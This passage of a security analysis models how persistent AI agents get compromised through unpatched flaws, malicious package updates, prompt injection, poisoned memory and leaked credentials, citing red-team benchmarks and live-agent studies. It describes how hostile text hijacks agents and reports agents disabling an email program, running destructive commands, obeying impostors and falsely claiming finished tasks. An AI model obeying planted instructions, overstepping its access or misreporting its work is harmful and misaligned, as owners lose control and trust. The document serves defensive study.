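The risks in this table account for how much delays vary as well as their average. The weekly schedule is slightly riskier than a constant delay of 4.5 days (6.5%) because some fixes are applied after attacks start on day 5.

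The waits for the next check and the next restart add up, so an agent that checks for patches every day but restarts only once a week has an average delay of about four days. An owner could keep every delay within three days by checking every two days and installing patches within a day of finding them.

### Faulty patches

A new patch may itself be faulty, which is a reason to let other people try it first. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this choice into a formula. As time passes without complaints, the chance that a patch has an undiscovered fault, p_fail, goes down, while the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw, p_breach, goes up. If installation itself costs almost nothing, the best time to patch is the first day on which

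p_fail ≤ k × p_breach

where k is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 (18%) of these patches. Half of the faults were found within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. The paper recommends patching after 10 or 30 days, the points where the curve of discovered faults bends.

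Those two numbers come from the faulty patches alone. Incident reports were too incomplete to estimate p_breach, so the recommendation doesn't balance the two risks. In the standard example, the one-year risk is 15% with a 10-day wait and 41% with a 30-day wait.

Combining the old fault data with the example's attack rate gives a rough comparison of the risks of waiting and of patching immediately. If an owner waits 17.5 days to fix an n-day that attackers will exploit, the wait avoids an 8.9% chance of installing a faulty patch but adds a 6.1% chance of compromise. Immediate patching is therefore better if a break-in costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a bad patch. For a flaw picked at random, which has a 1.4% chance of exploitation according to VulnCheck, a break-in would have to cost about 100 times as much as a bad patch to justify patching immediately. It therefore makes sense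 to hurry for some flaws and not for others.

Several of the inputs have changed since 2002. Beattie and colleagues relied on earlier research which found that exploitation peaked long after a fix was released, whereas attackers now often start within days of the release or before it. A bad patch may be easier to reverse if the operator has kept the previous container image, and a break-in may do more damage if the program holds the keys to someone's email and bank account. The share of faulty patches may also have risen or fallen. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later modelled the trade-off for large organisations, treating each patch as a shock to both confidentiality and availability, but any such model still needs current failure rates.

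### The outages of November 2026

The number of patches has grown. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

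In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic, several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency's classified network. Officials and security companies quickly linked them to hurried patching. Reuters' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) quotes one security company's technology chief as saying that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". The article calls patching a likely major factor but says the causes remain unclear.

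The evidence is firmest for the NSA outage. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and several other sources traced it to patching PHP flaws. But the outage came nearly four weeks after the agencies' PHP warning, so the patch may not have been rushed.

The evidence that patches caused the bank outages is weaker. It comes from three unnamed people who, according to Stanciuc, described private talks to The Washington Sun, and from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug".

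Other organisations gave causes that had little to do with urgent security fixes. According to ABC News, flights stopped after technicians replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an old network with data. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the Microsoft 365 outage to a hidden Windows defect that emerged when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the defect to a July update. The defect took about four months to appear, so waiting two weeks to install the update would not have revealed it.

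That leaves one fairly well-supported case and several doubtful ones. These cases show that a bad patch can be expensive, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody has counted the patches that caused no trouble. The owner of a single agent also has less to lose than a bank if an update fails, especially if the previous version is ready to restore.

### When the update is the attack

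Some updates are harmful on purpose. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, describes attackers who steal a maintainer's credentials or take over an abandoned package, publish a malicious version, and wait for automated tools to pull it into thousands of projects. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*, this works so well because many projects accept any compatible new version of a library, trusting code that nobody on the project has seen. The agents that update fastest are therefore the first to run the attacker's code.

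In November 2025, William Woodruff argued for "dependency cooldowns", under which a project installs a new version only after it has been public for a minimum time. His reasoning, which Willison (2025) summarises in *21st November 2025*, is that people usually spot malicious packages so quickly that an attack has only a few hours to work. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) recounts Woodruff's review of ten attacks. Eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a 7-day cooldown would have stopped most of them, and a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one.

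Ten attacks is a small sample, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Heffner reports in *Patch fast let it bake* that a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, was available for about three hours, and that the security company Socket flagged it within about six minutes. StepSecurity says most malicious releases are discovered within 24 hours. Tools for installing libraries increasingly support cooldowns. In *24th March 2026*, Willison (2026) lists several, including pnpm and Yarn, which both added the setting in September 2025.

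Critics object that cooldowns depend on other people not using them. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson calls those who install first unpaid testers who get hacked on everyone else's behalf, and proposes holding new uploads in a queue instead. insanitybit argues that Woodruff's figures may not hold once waiting becomes normal. Beattie and colleagues conceded much the same about their own advice in a 2002 footnote.

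The objection to a universal cooldown is strongest for attacks that only a victim would notice. Socket detected the Axios attack in six minutes, which suggests that automated scanners caught it by examining the package itself. They could do that even if every user waited to install it. An attacker could still write code that looks harmless to a scanner and activates later, and a universal cooldown would protect less against that.

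A cooldown also delays real fixes. In the standard example, an agent that checks for updates daily and installs them at once has an average delay of half a day and a one-year risk from software flaws of 4.3%. A 7-day cooldown on every update raises that risk to about 11%.

Whether a security fix should skip the wait depends on how likely the release is to be malicious. For a flaw already under attack, a 7-day wait adds about 3.3 percentage points to the chance of compromise. If a malicious release does as much damage as a break-in, and the wait would stop 80% of malicious releases, then waiting is better only if more than one release in 24 is malicious. That rate seems far too high for an established library.

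Whether to wait before patching is less clear for flaws with no known attacks. If 1.4% of them will be exploited, waiting 7 days adds an average 0.024% chance of compromise, and is safer than patching immediately if more than about one release in 3,400 is malicious. With Google's lower estimate of the exploited share (0.23%), the threshold is about one in 20,000. The true rate of malicious releases for a given library could be above or below these thresholds. A one-day wait is a reasonable compromise, because it adds only about a twelfth as much risk as a 7-day wait and would still have stopped the Axios attack.

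Before skipping a cooldown for an urgent security fix, an owner should look for confirmation that doesn't depend on the maintainer's account, such as a security agency's advisory, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. pnpm lets users exempt named packages from its cooldown, so an owner can install one urgent fix early and keep the wait for everything else.

### CISA's four questions

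CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the June directive that tells federal agencies which flaws to fix first, asks four questions about each one:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* summarises the resulting deadlines. The last column of the table below shows the one-year risk in the standard example if every exploited flaw stayed unpatched for that long after its fix came out.

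| Deadline | Typical flaws | Risk in the standard example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Publicly exposed, automatable, total control | 5.7% |
| 14 days | Most flaws in the KEV catalog | 22% |
| 60 days | Partial control of a less exposed system | 64% |
| Next system upgrade | None of the four risk factors | 91% if the upgrade is 180 days away |

Accounts differ on which flaws get the three-day deadline. AFCEA reports a CISA official as saying that three or more risk factors are enough, while *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes a three-day deadline and a check for earlier break-ins when all four apply. Both could be right if only the check requires all four. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its matching rules.

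Tenable explains that the previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix nearly every recent flaw in the catalog. The new one requires urgent fixes for fewer flaws. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

The model supports this approach as long as the questions identify the right flaws. A flaw that nobody ever attacks adds nothing to the risk, however long it stays open. But if one exploited n-day a year were wrongly deferred for 180 days, it would by itself carry a 44% one-year risk at the example's attack rate. That figure is close to a worst case, because deferred flaws are harder to reach and to attack automatically, so their attack rate should be much lower.

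Relying on the KEV catalog also delays patching. If CISA lists a flaw five days after its fix and the deadline runs from the listing, a three-day deadline means patching eight days after the fix, with a risk of 12%. A 14-day deadline raises the risk to about 29%. The delay was similar for the PHP flaws. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported the order on Tuesday 27 October, so an agency that waited for it and met the deadline would have patched eight days after the first warning.

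### Where a persistent agent falls

An agent that only makes outgoing connections has no public address, so the answer to CISA's first question would probably be no, even though attacks can reach the agent through what it reads. Suppose its image library has a flaw that lets attackers take total control with a malicious picture, and that they could automatically send such pictures to millions of mailboxes. If the flaw isn't yet in the KEV catalog, it has two risk factors and falls outside the three-day group. Defining exposure to include anything that outsiders can send to the flawed component would add a third risk factor.

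The wider definition fits agents better, though an agent that reads only files its owner wrote could reasonably count as unexposed.

The fourth question needs adjusting too. CISA publishes a general answer for each CVE, but it can't know what a particular agent keeps on the machine. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files counts as partial control, but if those files include access tokens for the owner's email and cloud storage, the practical effect may be closer to total control.

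With those two changes, the evidence supports a schedule along these lines:

| Type of flaw or update | When to act |
|---|---|
| Under attack, no fix available | Shut off the affected component now, and install the fix as soon as it comes out |
| Under attack, fix available | The same day, without a cooldown, followed by a check for signs of a break-in |
| No known attacks, but strangers' input can reach it and it gives broad control or exposes credentials | Within 3 days, including a one-day cooldown for libraries |
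| Other security flaws that strangers' input can reach | Within 14 days, including a 7-day cooldown for libraries |
| Flaws that no outside input can reach | At the next planned update |
| Updates with no security fix | After a cooldown of at least 7 days |

A daily automatic check can handle most of this. The owner mainly has to decide which fixes skip the cooldown and make sure the agent restarts afterwards. If an owner can't sort the flaws, installing every update after a one-day cooldown is probably better than patching once a month.

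If the owner fixed every exploited flaw in the standard example within three days, the one-year risk would be at most 5.7%. If the owner misjudged a quarter of them and fixed those after 14 days, the risk would be about 10%. The 14-day group is the weakest part of the schedule, so the owner should move a flaw out of it as soon as attacks are reported.

Shutting off a component is the only step in the table that works before a fix exists. For the PHP flaws, US agencies advised updating immediately or taking systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). Beattie and colleagues left this option out of their model, reasoning that an organisation that can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. That is less true of an agent with several separate tools, because its owner could turn off the browser for a few days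 while the agent continues to manage a calendar.

In the model, shutting off a component sets its running share to zero. Suppose each zero-day in the standard example becomes public four days before its fix, and the owner immediately shuts off the affected component until the fix is in place. Attackers then have three days instead of seven. If the owner also patches the n-days by day 5, the one-year risk falls to 1.8%, less than half the risk with instant patching alone. Hostile emails or pages that arrive while the component is off can wait in a queue, but the component will process them with the fixed code when it restarts.

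## Flaws that no patch removes

A correct patch ends the risk from a coding error as soon as the agent runs it. Prompt injection, in which planted text makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions, exploits a weakness in how language models handle text. No patch removes that weakness, so the patch delay D doesn't apply. The risk depends on how easily hostile text misleads the model and how much of it the agent reads.

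### Why prompt injection differs from a coding error

A coding error usually gives the same result every time. A picture that exploits a flaw in an image library works against agents running the old version and fails against agents running the fixed one.

Databases have a weakness that looks like prompt injection. In an attack called SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

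Language models have no equivalent separation. As Xu and Chen explain, an agent's software joins trusted instructions and untrusted content into one input, and the model often has no reliable way to tell them apart. Developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive inside a document, and this usually works. But a model's output is partly random and sensitive to wording, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated or reworded. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

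A new model can make attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, but in 0.56% against its successor, Opus 5. A more capable model isn't always harder to mislead, though. In a test of agents that use a web browser, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5.

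### Risk over many hostile texts

Let p be the chance that one hostile text makes the agent do what the attacker wants. If every text is an independent chance, the agent gets through n of them safely with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001 and the agent reads ten hostile texts a day, the risk is 1% on the first day, 26% after 30 days, and 97% after a year, when n has reached 3,650. For small p, the formula is approximately 1 − exp(−p·n), which has the same form as the formula for software flaws, with hostile texts in place of days under attack.

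As with other attacks that arrive in content, running for more hours raises this risk only if the agent reads more hostile text. The one-year risk is 97% at ten hostile texts a day, 31% at one a day and 5% at one a week. Ten a day is probably far more than most agents read. For an agent that reads 200 items a day, that would be one in every 20. If one item in 2,000 were hostile, the agent would read about 37 hostile texts a year and the risk would be 3.6%. There seem to be no good measurements of how many an ordinary agent reads.

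A low chance of success per attack (p) protects any one owner better than it protects owners as a group. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. If an email with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success went to 100,000 agents, it would mislead about 100 of them.

Prompt injection adds to the risk from software flaws. If the agent in the standard example also reads one hostile text a day, again assuming p = 0.001, its one-year risk rises from 53% to 67%. With instant patching, the risk rises from 4% to 33%. Prompt injection could easily be most of the remaining risk for an owner who already patches quickly.

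### When only some agents are vulnerable

These figures assume that every agent has the same p. Suppose instead that one agent in ten has a p of 0.01 and the other nine are immune. The average is still 0.001, but the share of agents that attackers have compromised at least once grows very differently:

| Time, at ten hostile texts a day | All agents have p = 0.001 | One in ten has p = 0.01, the rest are immune |
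|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 week | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| 30 days | 26% | 9.5% |
| 1 year | 97% | 10% |

After a year, attackers have compromised nearly all of the vulnerable agents and none of the others. A one-day test couldn't distinguish the two fleets, so scaling a short test's result up to a year can give an answer almost ten times too high.

Differences in vulnerability don't lower the risk if they are between tasks instead of between agents. Suppose that every agent is immune to nine hostile texts in ten and has a 0.01 chance of being misled by the tenth, perhaps because it is easier to mislead when clicking through a website than when reading email. If every agent encounters both kinds of text, the average chance is still 0.001 per text for each agent, and the one-year risk is 97% again. An owner could lower that risk by not giving the agent the kind of task at which it is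 weak.

### Success rates by number of attempts

Most of the public measurements come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI companies, in which attackers had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

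Gray Swan builds its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from attacks like these. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked against several models. The table below combines its results with those in Anthropic's July card and older figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat. The last column shows what the formula predicts if every attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

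| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark, July | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark, September | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
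| Claude Fable 5.1 | IPI benchmark, September | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |

For the first three models, the formula overstates the effect of repetition, which suggests that some attacks or scenarios work easily and others hardly ever do. The prediction for Fable 5.1 uses its unrounded rate of five successes in 7,124 runs (about 0.07%). It matches the measured result, but five successes are too few to show whether the remaining weakness is spread evenly across attacks and scenarios.

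An attack's chance of success depends as much on the setting as on the model. After 15 attempts, the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and zero when it used other tools. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the older Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed.

Other companies' models did worse in the September results. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of them, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison. Anthropic has since released newer models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

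The benchmark probably makes new models look more secure than they will be in wide use. Anthropic explains that models from the competitions tend to score worse because people tailored attacks to them, so it reports only models that were not included. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody had tailored attacks to the models in the results, as attackers will once those models are widely used.

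Changing the test can also change the result. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. So p depends on the task and the set of attacks as well as the model.

### What adaptive tests add

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. So Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then runs it against new models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

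Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. That rate is far higher than on the IPI benchmark, where coding was one of the model's strengths.

Shade's results also show how uneven the weakness can be. In the July computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. The success rate was 7.5% in that one scenario and zero in the other 13, so the overall average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of them.

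On the same coding test, Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, while Sonnet 5's barely changed. The September tests included a safeguard that passes some requests about hacking or biology to the older Opus 4.8, which Shade had misled much more often in July. This may explain part of the rise. If so, a safeguard against misuse made the agent easier to hijack. But Anthropic found no such effect on the IPI benchmark, where Fable 5.1 was about as robust with the older model answering as without it.

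Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. For ordinary hostile text, such as a trap on a web page written for any visiting agent, p is probably well below Shade's rates. But an attacker who wants to hijack an OpenClaw agent can install the same free program, connect it to the same model and practise in private. The attacker would lack only the owner's instructions and notes. Adaptive tests may be a fair guide to that attacker's chances, and repeated attempts are less likely to be noticed if the agent works at night and nobody reads its logs.

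### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

Tests with fixed scenarios cover only the failures their designers thought of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks talking to six OpenClaw agents and trying to make them fail. The agents, four using the Kimi K2.5 model and two using Claude Opus 4.6, were set up on isolated virtual machines that ran around the clock.

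The agents could use email, the chat service Discord, stored files and an unrestricted command line, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions.

The paper presents eleven case studies of failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, accepted an impostor as their owner and ran destructive commands. Some got stuck in loops that used up computing resources, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. One agent, trying to keep information confidential, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they had not.

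Not all eleven cases are security flaws. One is about how agents reflect the values of the company that supplies their model. The paper also describes five cases in which the agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge an email and by recognising an attack in a broadcast message.

The study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic set-up, but it can't show how often. Without a count of all attempts, the eleven failures could have come from 20 attempts or from 2,000. Shapira and colleagues also chose the cases to illustrate different problems, and they had twenty experts trying to break the agents, which is rare for agents that people own.

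It also was not much of a test of unattended operation, because people started most of the agents' actions and software faults often kept the scheduled background checks from running.

### Attacks that stay in memory

A successful prompt injection normally affects one session. If the agent saves the hostile text in notes that it loads every session, the text can affect later sessions too, even without the original email or web page. The model also has more reason to trust the text when it comes from the agent's own memory. Installing updates or switching to a better model doesn't remove the note.

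Memory affects how long an attack lasts more than how likely the first success is. If p is again 0.001, the agent reads one hostile text a day, and each successful attack lasts an hour, an attacker influences the agent for about one hour in every 24,000. If each successful attack instead stays in memory for 90 days, the attacker influences the agent about 9% of the time. The attacker could also raise p for later texts, for instance by planting a note that a certain sender is trustworthy.

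In tests, Zhang and colleagues showed how readily OpenClaw agents can save false claims, but a model may be more likely to refuse to save a hidden command.

In *AGENT-FENCE*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested eight types of agent without long-term memory, all built around the same language model, Qwen2.5-32B. They introduced 14 kinds of attack gradually over long conversations. On average, attacks led to a security failure between 29% and 51% of the time, depending on the agent's design. Placing hostile passages in documents that the agent looked up succeeded 47% of the time, and slipping changes into its plan succeeded 44% of the time.

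In a further test on two of the agents, turning off persistent memory reduced failures from these two kinds of attack by up to 35%, but most still occurred. The model tested is much weaker than current ones, so the reduction is a better guide than the failure rates.

None of these experiments ran for close to a year. Xu and Chen list the lack of long-duration tests as a main challenge for the field, although Baek and colleagues caution that the shortage they found in the studies they reviewed may not hold for all research. Without longer tests, we don't know how long planted instructions usually survive. An agent that regularly rewrites its notes might lose the instructions within days or copy them into every new summary.

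### Lowering the chance of success

Owners can choose a model that attackers find harder to mislead, and some products add filters around it. Anthropic's "probes" inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or file, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the September coding test, the probes cut Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once from 31 to 18. If the probes reduced a p of 0.001 by the same factor as the success rate, the one-year risk would fall from 31% to 8% at one hostile text a day, but only from 97% to 55% at ten a day.

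The probes don't always help this much. VentureBeat reports that in the computer-use test with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. When attacks rarely succeed even without the probes, as with Sonnet 5 in coding, the difference can be too small to measure.

Anthropic's "auto mode" adds a second filter, which blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. In the July browser test, attacks without safeguards succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and in 11 against Opus 5. Auto mode reduced both numbers to zero. This is the best result for any defence here, and it led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers.

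But zero successes in a test don't make p zero. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, for a total of 1,290. An agent with a p of 0.001 would have a 28% chance of resisting all 1,290, yet its one-year risk at ten hostile texts a day would be 97%. Auto mode gave the same result with several models, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but all of them faced the same 129 scenarios. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both filters independently. An attacker who knows about both could write a text designed to defeat both, so their failures may be correlated.

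These filters are also part of Anthropic's own products. An owner who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get them.

### Reading less hostile text

Reducing n lowers the risk with any model. An owner can let the agent read messages only from known senders, remove news feeds and social networks from its background checks, or limit its browsing to a list of sites. At a p of 0.001, going from one hostile text a day to one a week lowers the one-year risk from 31% to 5%, about as much as a sixfold or sevenfold reduction in p would.

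This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the restrictions keep hostile text out. But an attacker can take over a known sender's account, and a permitted website may carry comments from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, several failures began with a message from someone who was not the owner, so a rule that only the owner may give instructions would probably have prevented some of them. The case in which someone impersonated the owner shows that such a rule also needs a reliable way to check who sent a message.

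### Limiting the damage

According to Anthropic, an agent is most at risk when it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An owner can split these abilities between two agents. One could read email from strangers and write summaries but not send anything, while the other sends messages but never sees the original emails. Hostile instructions in an email might still end up in the summary, so the second agent should treat the summary as untrusted too.

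Requiring the owner's approval for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients has a similar effect. A successful injection then produces a request instead of a payment, but this only helps if the owner reads requests before approving them. Preventing the agent from editing its own instructions would remove one place where an attack can persist.

The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. Puppala and colleagues found that agents with the same model can differ widely in how often they fail, so the design around the model matters. They also found that limiting how often an agent may retry a failed step reduced attacks that run up its owner's bills. Auto mode's second filter is also a form of damage control, but the published results combine it with the probes, so its separate contribution isn't clear. Short-lived credentials and clean rebuilds can limit how long an attacker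 benefits, whether the attack used a coding error or a sentence in an email.

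## How long access should last before it expires

Access expiry means that a credential or permission automatically stops working after a set time. It limits the damage from a compromise but does little to prevent one. In the standard example, the one-year risk of a compromise is 53% whether the agent's keys last for an hour or never expire. A short lifetime works well against a thief who copies a credential and uses it days later, but poorly against one who uses it within a minute. It barely helps against an attacker who stays on the machine, because they can take the next credential too.

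### What agents hold

The credentials that agents use vary widely in how long they last. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and it usually works until someone revokes it. An access token does the same job for a limited time, often about an hour, but the refresh token that renews it may last for months. A browser session is a login that a website recognises by a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without the password or a second login step.

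The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes how employees connect personal agents to work systems by clicking "Allow" on an OAuth request, saving passwords in the agent's browser, creating long-term API keys, or running the agent on a laptop where it can reach whatever the laptop can. Agents can also pick up credentials that nobody meant to give them. According to The Hacker News' *Secrets Sprawl Is an Identity Problem* (2026), a coding agent with broad access to a project may read keys that a developer left in a configuration file months earlier, even if its task doesn't need them.

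With standing access, all of an agent's credentials work at the moment of a break-in, so an attacker who compromises one machine can get into dozens of accounts. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined 6,943 machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages and stole credentials. It found more than 10 secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) on 44% of the machines and more than 100 on 5%. Most of the machines were automated build servers, which run unattended like persistent agents. Together, the machines held 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each. An owner who replaces a key may have to find every copy that a program still uses.

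The damage can also spread to other organisations. Kutscher describes attackers who stole keys and personal access tokens from software suppliers and used them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers.

### When a thief copies a credential

Let L be a credential's lifetime and u the average time a thief needs to start using a copy. Suppose the thief copies it at a random point in its lifetime and is equally likely to act at any moment after that. If the credential has time x left, the thief uses it before it expires with probability 1 − exp(−x/u). Averaging over all values of x from 0 to L gives the chance that the stolen copy works:

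1 − (u/L)(1 − exp(−L/u))

| Lifetime (L) | Thief needs 1 day (u) | Thief needs 17 minutes | Thief needs 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 day | 37% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 72% | 98% |
| 5 minutes | 0.2% | 13% | 80% |

Protection depends only on the ratio of the access lifetime, L, to the time a thief takes, u. If a thief is ten times faster, the lifetime must be ten times shorter to give the same protection.

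Expiry also limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A 90-day key has 45 days left on average when a thief copies it, while a one-hour token has 30 minutes. In half an hour, the thief may be able to download a mailbox but can't keep reading new mail for a month.

The formula covers only credentials that still work when the thief copies them. Many copies sit in backups, logs and forgotten files, where a thief may find them much later. A 90-day key in a year-old backup will have expired, but a key without an expiry date may still open the account.

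### Leaked keys can work for years

Owners often fail to revoke keys even after publishing them by accident. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked when it first found them on GitHub. In January 2026, 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

Most keys that get revoked seem to be revoked early. Nearly 70% of the keys in the 2022 group still worked in January 2025, and only about one in twelve of those stopped working over the following year. At that pace, half of the keys that still worked in January 2026 would still work almost eight years later.

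Truffle Security found something similar on two other code-hosting sites, GitLab and Bitbucket. Of more than 22,000 secrets that worked at first, 80.9% still worked six months later.

Owners were also slow to remove leaked secrets in 2018. Researchers who monitored GitHub from that April saw about 6% of leaked secrets disappear within an hour and 12% within a day, but 81% were still there after 16 days. None of the owners who removed a secret also rewrote the project's history, so anyone could still find the secret in that history.

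These figures mostly describe long-lived keys, because a one-hour token has usually expired before a researcher tests it. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but its explanation for the delay is plausible: teams avoid replacing keys because a mistake could stop a working system. A key with an expiry date stops working even if nobody notices the leak. If the keys from 2022 had expired after 90 days, none would work now.

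### How quickly thieves use what they find

Thieves act on leaked keys much faster than owners do. For Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers leaked working keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The first attempt to use one came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which 75 private GitHub projects containing live AWS keys were made public for between one minute and 12 hours. Nobody noticed a project until it had been public for about six minutes. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites tests by Cybenari in which someone used a token planted on GitHub within 127 seconds and one planted on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript libraries, within 60 seconds.

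These times are measured from publication, so they include the search for the key, whereas u starts when the thief already has it. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) comes closer to measuring u. It covers five days in May 2026 when visitors took AWS keys from a decoy that imitated AI infrastructure. They tested most of those keys on Amazon's systems in under 90 seconds.

Someone who tests a key isn't always an attacker, though. When a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub, alerts arrived within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from one company. The researcher notes that a security company, a researcher or an attacker may pick up such keys. In another of the researcher's tests, no one tried the keys for days, though a crawler may have collected them long before that. A value of u around a minute therefore seems right for thieves who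 automate their search and know what they are looking for, and a day or more for people who sort through stolen files by hand.

Automation may be making fast attacks more common. On 8 September 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that an attacker had used AI agents to take thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt, a set of agent instructions and prepared playbooks for scanning and collecting. The agents fixed errors and switched network addresses without an operator. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the credentials belonged to third parties. CyberInsider (2026) dates the intrusion to the second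 quarter of the year, at least two months before Google's report.

Whether expiry helps against such a campaign depends on how soon the attacker uses the credentials. If agents collected one-hour tokens at a steady pace for six hours and the attacker tried them all at the end, only about 8% would still work. If the agents used each token about a minute after taking it, 98% would work. Nearly all 90-day keys would work in either case.

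### When the attacker stays

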